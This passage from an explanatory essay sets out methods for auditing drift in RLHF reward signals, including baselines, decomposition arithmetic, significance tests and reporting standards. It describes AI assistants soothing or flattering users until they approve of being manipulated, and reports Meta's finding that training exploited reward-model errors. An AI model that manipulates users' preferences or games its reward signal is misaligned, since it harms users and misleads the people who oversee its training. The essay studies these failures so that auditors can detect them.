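The result depends on the choice of T. The man who lost money was content on the day he got the soothing advice, angry when the bill arrived, and may be grateful for the lesson a year later. Kanwal and Tran use a fixed end point for simplicity, but suggest two alternatives: requiring endorsement over a period, or summing discounted regret over time.

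The deeper problem is that influencing people's judgment can also make them approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues show this with Alice, the woman who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Suppose the assistant learned in training to maximize her future satisfaction. It soothes her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and sincerely endorses what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her when she made the request. Her endorsement can't settle whether the influence was legitimate, because the influence changed her judgment.

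A small calculation shows how little approval may be worth. Suppose half the changes in a group are legitimate, and 90% of the people who changed legitimately later approve. If manipulation wins approval from 85% of the people it works on, the chance that an approved change is legitimate is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 51%

which is barely better than the 50% the auditor started with. Disapproval is a little more informative, since only 40% of the disapproved changes would be legitimate.

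Later approval should count as some evidence that a change was legitimate. An adult who is glad she learned to read is also judging by standards her education gave her, and few people think her approval is worthless. A defender of final Alice can add that earlier influences shaped initial Alice's fear of unhealthy food too. But because the influence in question shaped the standards behind the later approval, that approval needs support from evidence the influence did not produce.

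Kanwal and Tran add two limits that can provide some of this support. The first, epistemic integrity, requires that the factual errors behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. It would catch an assistant that soothed Alice by understating the risks of her diet, but not one that made her care less about the risks without changing her beliefs.

The second limit concerns the size of the change. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences a person is expected to have with the AI and those expected under some reference system. Kanwal and Tran require

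Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

where B is a total budget for influence. Suppose the share of people who prefer the blunt answer is 5, 10 and 14 points lower with the AI than under the reference system after four, eight and twelve months. The total is 29, which would exceed a budget of 25. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any moment. With δ_max set at 10, preferences could move by ten points overnight and pass. An auditor concerned about speed should also check how much the gap grows from one measurement to the next.

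Neither version of this limit separates good changes from bad ones, since learning may change a student a great deal and a small change may be harmful. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right reference system for an educational AI. They also warn that a reference with no intervention is inadequate if people are already on a path of addiction, discrimination or violence.

### A veto for every version of the person

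Carroll and colleagues avoid the circularity by giving the earlier self a say too. They call an AI's policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total value of policy π as judged by the person in state of mind θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Alice's assistant fails this test if initial Alice would rather have had no assistant than one that soothed her into bad habits. A tutor passes if the student would rather have it than not, both before and after learning.

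The drawback of this protection is that an objection the person would make in any state of mind they could reach is enough to rule out an action, even if only manipulation could produce that state. Suppose an assistant could use accurate evidence to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. The version of that person who believes the theory might prefer that the assistant did nothing. Because one such objection is enough, the test often permits only inaction.

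The test also applies to the AI's conduct, but an auditor has to judge the preference that resulted. The man who lost money would probably say, by both his old and his new preferences, that he would have been better off without the assistant, so its conduct fails the test. Yet he correctly learned that soothing advice can lose him money, and the reward signal should follow his new preference for hearing "No" first. An auditor who rejected every judgment that resulted from an AI's bad conduct would discard much of what people learn from its mistakes.

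### Asking beforehand, disclosing the influence and asking again

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power an AI system has over people's preferences, the more evidence we should require before treating those preferences as a sign of their welfare. Its requirements include reflective endorsement, disclosure, the ability to contest or reverse the influence, and independent measures of well-being. An auditor can't meet all of these for every item, but three checks make it harder for manipulation to produce later approval.

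Before people start using an assistant, the auditor can ask which ways of changing their judgment they would accept. The assistant can't have influenced these answers. It is better to ask about methods of persuasion than about outcomes, because few people can predict what they will want after an experience they haven't had, and holding them to their first request would leave them no room to change their minds for good reasons. But most people can say whether they would accept being swayed by new evidence, an emotional appeal or flattery. For panelists who have already used AI for years, it is too late to ask beforehand about that use.

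The auditor can also tell panelists what influenced their new preference and check whether they keep it. For example, panelists might learn that their assistant became gentler because users rated gentle answers higher. Some would change their answer when asked again regardless of what they were told, so a randomly chosen half should answer again without the disclosure. If 30% of the informed group return to the blunt answer, compared with 12% of the others, the disclosure accounts for about 18 of the 30 percentage points.

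In the earlier calculation, suppose disclosure cut approval among manipulated people from 85% to 40% and left approval of legitimate changes at 90%. The chance that an approved change was legitimate would then rise from 51% to 69%. But disclosure can produce errors in both directions. People may invent reasons for a preference they already have, as participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment did for answers they had not chosen. Others may reject a sound conclusion because they resent how they came to it.

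Asking people again after a period away from AI tests whether a preference depends on continued exposure. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the shift towards personal interests was no longer detectable on the next dilemma, which is a good reason not to build it into a reward signal. But the shifts in moral judgment that Teng and colleagues produced with a persuasive chatbot were still there two weeks later. They suggest that persuasion by AI may last even longer than ordinary social influence, though they did not test human persuaders for comparison. An auditor learns more from a preference that fades, which is evidence against following it, than from one that persists, because people can retain a manipulated opinion just as well as a lesson.

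### Coding rules for real conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues needed a similar distinction that a language model could apply to about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not authentically their own, or act against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince the person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

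Transcripts seldom show what someone authentically values, so the study mainly measured the potential for distortion. For values, it rated how far users handed moral judgment over to the AI. Occasionally asking for its opinion counted as mild, while asking "Do you think I'm a good person?" more than 40 times counted as severe. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, users almost always asked for the AI's moral verdicts and seldom pushed back.

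A separate set of rules covers value distortion that actually happened. To record it, the coder needs evidence that the user adopted a value because of the conversation and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. The rules list signs that distinguish this from legitimate development:

| | Signs of distortion | Signs of legitimate development |
|---|---|---|
| **Reaching the view** | The user takes over the AI's moral framing wholesale and later rejects it. | The user engages with the AI, pushes back and works out a position. |
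| **Feelings about it** | The user feels talked into the view or resents having deferred to the AI. | The user feels clarity or relief. |
| **Fit with other values** | The view conflicts with the user's feelings or instincts, and the user blames the AI for the conflict. | The view fits the user's deeper commitments. |
| **Ownership** | "You convinced me" | "I've decided" |

A change of view that follows from correcting a factual mistake does not count as distortion. Regret about how an action turned out does not count either, unless the user also regrets adopting the value behind it. If the evidence is unclear, the coder records the default, "Unknown".

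The table below combines the rates of severe potential published by Anthropic with the rates of actual distortion in the study.

| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Actual distortion detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | none |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

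Failing to detect value distortion is weak evidence that it didn't happen. Sharma and colleagues checked their classifiers for false beliefs and regretted actions against a handful of real cases, but they found no real case to check their value distortion classifier against. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, they report a below-average approval rate for conversations with actual value distortion, so the classifier must have flagged some, but nobody has shown how many true cases it misses.

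The classifiers for potential distortion are better validated. On 50 conversations, the model gave the same severity rating as a human labeler 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. However, a cheaper model used for earlier screening removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

Single transcripts also leave out much of what an auditor needs. Users may regret a decision without returning to tell the AI. They may not recognize for years that their values have shifted, and someone who slowly comes to dislike correction may never show it in any single conversation. The rules for potential also exclude cases where the AI mainly validates a value judgment the user already holds, so flattery that hardens an existing opinion can be missed.

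Requiring regret brings back the circularity. A user whom the AI has completely won over feels no regret and may well report clarity, relief and ownership, which the rules list as signs of legitimate development. The results for false beliefs suggest that this matters. A coder can check those beliefs against the facts even if the user doesn't object. Most of the users in whom the study detected distorted beliefs still expressed those beliefs and no regret, and they approved of these conversations more often than average. Value judgments rarely allow such an outside check, so the coding rules depend on the user's own objections.

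An ordinary reward model can't be relied on to make the distinction either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite responses that take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses that a standard reward model scored highest did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgment. The grading was noisy, and the prompts were not typical of real use.

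### Questions for an auditor

An auditor can ask the following questions, in order, about a changed judgment. The early ones take less work to answer and sometimes make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Did the judgment really change?** Compare the change with how often the same people contradict themselves on repeated items. If it is no larger than that, record no change and stop.
2. **Does it rest on a factual belief that evidence can check?** If the belief is false, correct it and ask again. If it is true and explains the change, the reward signal should normally follow, even if the person learned it from AI or through a bad experience.
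3. **What caused the change?** Record AI, something else or unknown. If the cause is fatigue or a misread instruction, don't follow the change. Otherwise, continue.
4. **Could the person have steered it?** Find out whether they knew about the influence, had an alternative and could have stopped or gone back.
5. **Would they have accepted the method beforehand?** Use answers they gave before the influence began. If there are none, say so, and don't reconstruct them from what the person says now.
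6. **Does the judgment survive disclosure and a period away from AI?** Compare the result with that of people who answered again without either.
7. **Does following it leave people better or worse off by a measure other than their approval?** For the antibiotics item, check whether people who read the gentle answer understand the correction and act on it.

The auditor can record a change as legitimate if the process was open, the person could have turned back, and the judgment passes the checks. The auditor can record it as illegitimate if it depended on concealment or on a method the person had rejected, and nothing else supports it. The auditor should record it as "undetermined" if the person's present approval is the only evidence in favor, if the answers to questions 4 to 7 conflict, or if reviewers with the same evidence reach different verdicts.

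An auditor should keep undetermined changes in the results. If reviewers classify 30 of 100 changed judgments as legitimate, 20 as illegitimate and 50 as undetermined, the legitimate share is between 30% and 80%. Dropping the undetermined cases would give 60% and hide how little the auditor knows. Kanwal and Tran advise keeping people's options open when preferences are uncertain. To apply this to the reward signal, a developer could, for example, let users choose how bluntly the assistant corrects them and put off training every answer towards one style.

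Suppose a panelist preferred the blunt answer in 2022 and now prefers the gentle one. She knows that antibiotics don't act on viruses, and she has used a soothing assistant for four years. She keeps her preference after learning why the assistant became gentler, and again after two weeks without it, but nobody asked her in 2022 what kinds of influence she would accept, so the auditor should record her change as undetermined. If a trial then found that readers of the gentle answer were as likely as readers of the blunt one to understand the correction and give up on antibiotics, the auditor would have a reason, independent of her approval, to follow her new preference. The auditor would have a reason not to follow it if many readers of the gentle answer stopped before reaching the correction in the fourth sentence.

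## A worked audit with several baselines

An auditor may have to report on the reward signal as a whole even if one panelist's change of mind remains unresolved. The hypothetical audit below, with illustrative numbers, shows how to use the baselines together.

A developer used reward signal R0 in 2022 and uses R1 in 2026. The auditor has 1,000 comparisons from 2022, with the majority choice of nine labelers on each. These choices are the historical snapshot, H0. In 2026, nine members of a present-day panel judge each of the same comparisons, and their majority choices are H1. The agreement scores are:

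| | Past judgments, H0 | Present judgments, H1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old signal, R0 | 80% | 72% |
| New signal, R1 | 70% | 79% |

Nine judges per comparison are expensive, but one would not be enough. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, judges repeated their choices only 68% of the time. At that rate, a single judge who went through the 1,000 comparisons twice would choose differently on about 320 of them, even if their views had not changed.

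Single labels can also hide a change in the reward signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained reward models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Tested on one randomly chosen label per comparison, an untrained reward model scored 59.0% and trained ones scored between 58.9% and 60.2%. On comparisons where three annotators agreed, the untrained model scored 66.8% and the trained ones about 71%. But an auditor who kept only unanimous comparisons would lose the contested ones, where people are most likely to have changed their minds, while one who used the majority of nine labels would keep them.

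### Splitting the change in both orders

Measured against the judges of its own time, the developer's signal went from 80% to 79%. Someone who saw only those two figures would conclude that almost nothing had happened. To find out how much of the change of −1 point came from the signal and how much from people, the auditor changes one at a time. Changing the signal first gives

(70 − 80) + (79 − 70) = −10 + 9 = −1

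so the new signal costs 10 points and the change in people adds 9. Changing people first gives

(72 − 80) + (79 − 72) = −8 + 7 = −1

so the change in people costs 8 points and the new signal adds 7.

Both calculations are exact, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether retraining helped, because each signal fits the people of its own time. Retraining made the signal worse by the judgments of 2022 and better by those of 2026. The report needs both splits because the developer would look careless if the auditor published only the first and responsive if the auditor published only the second.

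It would be convenient to use the order in which things really happened, but the developer retrained in stages while people were changing, so there was no single order. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends a three-part split for such cases. It gives the effect of each change alone and reports what is left as a joint effect:

joint effect = 79 − 70 − 72 + 80 = +17

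The signal alone accounts for −10, people alone for −8, and their interaction for +17, for a total of −1. Naszodi compares the interaction to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. Crediting the whole drink to whichever was added second would be arbitrary.

Another solution is to average the two orders, as *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) does for a more general problem. Here the average is −1.5 points for the signal and +0.5 for people. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) object that averaging hides information when the two figures have opposite signs. They studied a method that economists use to split wage gaps and applied it to deaths in intensive care. In one group of patients, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences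 in the patients' condition on admission accounted for +2.1 points of that gap with women as the reference group and −0.7 with men, although the −0.7 was not statistically significant. Quintero and colleagues advise always reporting both figures.

The problem also arises with real reward models. Nie and colleagues tested models from different dates on batches of labels from different dates. Their September 2024 model matched 72.5% of that month's labels and 57.5% of those from late December. The December model matched 74.2% of both. If we switch to the newer labels first, that lowers agreement by 15 points, and then switching to the newer model raises it by 16.7. If we switch the model first, that raises agreement by 1.7 points, and then switching the labels makes no difference. Because the batches contained different conversations, this split can't separate a change in the judges from a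 change in the items. The invented audit avoids this limitation by having both sets of people judge the same 1,000 comparisons.

### The comparisons on which people did not change

The majority choice is the same in H0 and H1 on 850 comparisons and different on the other 150. Let u be the number of unchanged comparisons on which R0 matches people, and let c be the number of changed ones on which it matches the old choice. Each comparison has only two answers, so R0 matches the new choice on the remaining 150 − c. Then

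u + c = 800 and u + (150 − c) = 720

Adding the equations gives 2u + 150 = 1,520, so u = 685 and c = 115. The same calculation for R1 gives u = 670 and c = 30. Agreement on the unchanged comparisons therefore fell from 685 to 670. The snapshot and the present-day panel are identical on these comparisons, so the auditor would find this fall with either baseline, and nobody could defend it by saying that the signal followed a change in people's judgments.

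These 15 lost matches also account for the entire average effect of −1.5 points, because on the 150 changed comparisons R1 lost 85 matches with the old choices and gained 85 with the new ones, and these cancel in the average. The average is a fair summary of the comparisons on which people's choices stayed the same, but it leaves out every comparison on which they changed.

To test whether the fall exceeds noise, the auditor needs to know how many matches R1 lost and gained. Suppose it lost 60 and gained 45. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt McNemar's test of 1947 to this kind of problem. The original test statistic is

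(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = 15² / 105 ≈ 2.14

If losses and gains were equally likely, a value at least this large would occur about 14% of the time. Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact one-sided version, which calculates the probability of getting at least 60 heads in 105 fair coin tosses, about 9%. The fall may be real, but this test does not establish it.

The same net loss would be more convincing with fewer switches. If R1 had lost 30 matches and gained 15, the one-sided figure would be about 2%. If an auditor reports only 685 and 670, readers can't tell these cases apart.

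To have a 90% chance of detecting a fall of this size, the auditor would need about 3,400 unchanged comparisons, four times as many. The auditor can avoid most of the extra human work, because a comparison on which R0 and R1 prefer the same answer adds nothing to the estimated effect of changing the signal, whichever way people judge it. Here the signals differ on 105 of the unchanged comparisons and at most 145 of the others, so at most 250 in total. The auditor can score a large archive with both signals, which takes little effort, and send the panel all the comparisons on which they differ, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate the overall agreement scores. Kübler and colleagues used a similar idea to cut a test of language models by almost half while keeping most of the informative questions.

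Kübler and colleagues note that the same model can give different outputs on different hardware, so the auditor should score the archive twice with R0 and count how many preferences switch. "Unchanged" refers only to the majority, so a comparison on which the vote went from 9–0 to 5–4 counts as unchanged even though people's views moved a good deal.

### The comparisons on which people changed

R1 matches the new choice on 120 of the 150 changed comparisons, while R0 matched it on only 35. The developer's signal has clearly followed the change in people's choices. Whether it should have depends partly on what changed those choices.

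Suppose an exposure study attributes 70 of the changes to ordinary causes and 80 to AI. R1 matches the new choice on 55 of the 70 and 65 of the 80. Without AI, people would have made the new choice on the 70 and kept the old one on the 80. R1 matches the old choice on 80 − 65 = 15 of those, so its agreement with the no-AI counterfactual is

(670 + 55 + 15) / 1,000 = 74%

If R0 matches the new choice on 20 of the 70 and 15 of the 80, its agreement is (685 + 20 + 65) / 1,000 = 77%. The signal has drifted by −3 points against this baseline. The calculation assumes that AI had no effect on the 850 unchanged comparisons. It would miss cases where an assistant kept people from changing their minds by reinforcing their old view.

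Real studies seldom produce such a list. They compare groups of people and estimate, for example, that AI caused about 80 of the 150 changes, without identifying which 80. R1 still matches the old choice on 30 changed comparisons, but any number of those could be among the 80. R1's agreement with the no-AI counterfactual could therefore be anywhere from 71% to 77%, and R0's from 73% to 80%. The auditor could not tell whether agreement had risen or fallen. If the study's interval ran from 50 to 110 changes, R1's range would widen to 68% to 80%.

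Sorting the comparisons by type beforehand narrows these ranges. If the study finds that AI moved people towards gentle answers but hardly affected their views on length, the auditor can apply a separate estimate to each type. The rest of this audit uses item-by-item figures to show what an auditor would do with ideal data.

The auditor next gives the 150 comparisons to a deliberating panel. The panel keeps the new judgment on 60 of the 70 ordinary changes and 30 of the 80 that AI caused. The table shows how often each signal matches the new judgment in each of the four resulting groups.

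| Cause of the change | Verdict after deliberation | Comparisons | R0 matches new choice | R1 matches new choice | What to do |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary | Keep the new judgment | 60 | 18 | 49 | Follow the change and correct R1 on the 11 it misses. |
| Ordinary | Return to the old one | 10 | 2 | 6 | Repeat the judgments and look for fatigue or unclear instructions. |
| AI | Keep the new judgment | 30 | 7 | 25 | Follow the change if it also survives disclosure and time away from AI. |
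| AI | Return to the old one | 50 | 8 | 40 | Do not train on the new choices. Find what taught them to R1. |

The first group is a success, though a snapshot alone would have counted it as drift. The second group has only ten comparisons, so it may be mostly noise, and retraining on so few would be unwise whatever their cause. In the third group, people may have learned something from AI, but the panelists have also used AI for years, so their approval needs the extra checks.

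The last group matters most. R1 prefers the new answer on 40 of the 50 comparisons, and an auditor who looked only at present-day agreement would count all 40 as successes. If most of those 40 pair a blunt answer with a gentle one, the auditor should trace which training data rewarded the gentle answers, perhaps user ratings or labels written by an earlier model. The developer can then remove or reduce that source, retrain, and score all 50 comparisons again.

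Training R1 on the 50 comparisons, with the old choices as labels, would be quicker, but the auditor could then no longer use them as a test. R1's score on them would rise whether or not it had stopped rewarding the same thing elsewhere. If the developer needs corrective examples, it is better to write new comparisons of the same kind and have a panel deliberate on those.

A user might object that she wants the gentle answer now, and that a few dozen strangers who spent a weekend discussing it have no right to overrule her. This is a serious objection to forcing blunt answers on everyone, but a weaker one to removing the new choices from the training data, since she can still ask for gentleness and get it. The panel also kept 30 of the 80 changes, so it didn't reject AI's influence wholesale. Her own thumbs-up would not settle the matter, since Sharma and colleagues found that potentially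 distorting conversations received above-average approval across subject areas.

For the reflective baseline, the auditor uses the panel's verdict on the 150 comparisons and assumes that deliberation would leave the other 850 unchanged. A random sample of those should go to the panel as a check. R0 then matches 760 of the 1,000 reflective judgments and R1 matches 758. The results for the two signals are:

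| Baseline | R0 | R1 | Change, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Historical snapshot | 80.0% | 70.0% | −10.0 |
| Present-day panel for both signals | 72.0% | 79.0% | +7.0 |
| Judges of each signal's own time | 80.0% | 79.0% | −1.0 |
| No-AI counterfactual | 77.0% | 74.0% | −3.0 |
| Reflective baseline | 76.0% | 75.8% | −0.2 |

The last row looks reassuring only because a gain and a loss nearly cancel out. R1 matches the panel on 88 of the 150 changed comparisons, up from 75, but has lost 15 matches on the unchanged ones. Retraining gave the signal many preferences that people endorse on reflection, along with 40 that they reject.

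### What disagreement between baselines suggests

Each pattern in such a table narrows down the possible causes but doesn't prove any of them. In the guide below, "panel" means a present-day panel that judges both signals.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot agreement falls and panel agreement rises | The signal followed a change in people. | The cause of the change, then a deliberating panel's verdict on it |
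| Both fall | The signal got worse where people did not change. | Matches lost and gained on unchanged comparisons, then recent changes to the training data |
| The signal is the same, and matches the panel less well than the snapshot | The signal is out of date, or something has misled people. | What people have learned since, and a deliberating panel's verdict before any retraining |
| Panel agreement rises and no-AI agreement falls | The signal may be learning preferences that AI created. | Judgments after disclosure, after time away from AI and under randomly assigned assistants |
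| Snapshot and panel agreement are both high, but reflective agreement is low | People and the signal share an old mistake. | Comparisons with a known correct answer, and what happens to people who follow the advice |
| User ratings improve while experts or a recruited panel object | The signal has learned to please one source of feedback. | New comparisons from other sources, and features of style such as length or flattery |
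| Approval falls, but people still prefer the same answers | The judges have become stricter. | Anchor items, including answers with known flaws |
| Verdicts change with the wording or order of the answers | Some recorded choices are not firm preferences. | Repeated and reworded comparisons, with a "no preference" option |

Two sources of feedback also conflicted at Meta, where one reward model was trained on ordinary users' conversations and another on internal testers' conversations. For the twelfth version of the chat model, the first reward model scored the new answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. The second did so only 43.7% of the time. In a trial with real users, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited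 errors in the first reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement is a poor measure of what is good for people, but comparing sources of feedback is useful regardless.

In OpenAI's GPT-4o episode, even the user trial looked good, and only some expert testers had doubts. An auditor should therefore decide in advance how much disagreement from a small expert group will block a release, since a large, favorable user trial will look more impressive than a few experts' doubts.

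The remedy for unstable or conflicting verdicts depends on the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues would give less weight to answers with no preference behind them, but would rewrite a question that people understand in different ways. Detecting whether groups understand a question differently requires information about the judges and several items on the same idea.

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing any improvement in several rounds because some patterns appear only with time. Four agreement scores from two dates cannot show whether the 150 changes will last. A third round, even one limited to the changed comparisons, would show which changes people have already reversed.

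### What to report

An established standard offers a model for the human side of the report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. If a test has a human baseline, it asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and the conditions they worked under. If there is none, it asks the developer to explain why. A drift audit should report at least the following:

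1. The date and version of each reward signal, and how often the same signal changes its preference when run twice.
2. For each baseline, the number of judges, who they were, how the auditor recruited them, their exact instructions and any help they had from AI.
3. The number of comparisons, where they came from, how many the auditor dropped and why, and how many stayed sealed from the developer.
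4. The number of judges per comparison, how often they contradicted themselves, and the size of each majority.
5. All four agreement scores, with the split in both orders.
6. The number of comparisons on which people did not change, with the matches lost and gained on them.
7. The estimated effect of AI on the judges, with its interval, the design of the study, and whether the estimate applies to groups or single comparisons.
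8. The number of deliberating panels, who briefed them, and how far their verdicts differed.
9. The number of changes that remain undetermined, and the results with and without them.
10. The result that would have triggered a review, fixed in advance, and what the developer did about it.
11. Any baseline the auditor left out, and the reason.

A small team that cannot afford an exposure study or a deliberating panel can still report the four agreement scores and the test on unchanged comparisons, which need only an archive, a panel and two versions of the signal. It should then leave the causes of the other changes open.

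### Which baseline to put first

The order depends on the judges' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for people who label AI outputs. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have authority to decide how the system should behave. If the judges only extend the designers' judgment, the designers may overrule a label they disagree with. They need a stronger reason if the label is evidence, and a stronger one still if the judges have authority.

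**Regression testing** checks whether a new version still does what the developer already decided it should do. Here the labelers extend the designers' judgment, so the historical snapshot is the first baseline to check, starting with the unchanged comparisons. R1 would not pass automatically, because its 10-point fall calls for a review. The review would show that most of the fall comes from comparisons on which people changed their minds, and that the loss of 15 matches on the other comparisons needs a larger test.

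**Product fit** is about what users want now, so the present-day panel is the main baseline. Its members should resemble the user population, because their answers are evidence about what that population wants. Coyne points out that high agreement between annotators is the wrong test of quality here, because a varied population will disagree. The auditor should report the percentage who prefer each answer as well as the majority preference. R1 does well on this measure, gaining 7 points.

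**Long-term oversight** checks whether the signal and the people who judge it are changing in ways that people would accept on reflection. The reflective baseline is the main one here, the no-AI counterfactual supports it, and the snapshot serves as an alarm. If the panel's verdict is meant to bind the developer, Coyne's conditions for authority apply: the members should be a random or representative sample, and the developer should agree beforehand to accept their decisions. An overseer would ask about the 40 comparisons on which R1 learned a preference that AI created and the panel rejected, even though the overall reflective score hardly changed.

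Coyne's main recommendation is to separate the qualities that annotators judge instead of sending everything through one process, and an audit can do the same. Doctors should judge whether an answer about antibiotics is right, and their agreement with one another is a reasonable check. How blunt the answer should be is up to the people who will read it. If R1 lost its 15 matches on medical accuracy and gained its new ones on tone, the developer should fix the accuracy problem whatever the auditor decides about tone.
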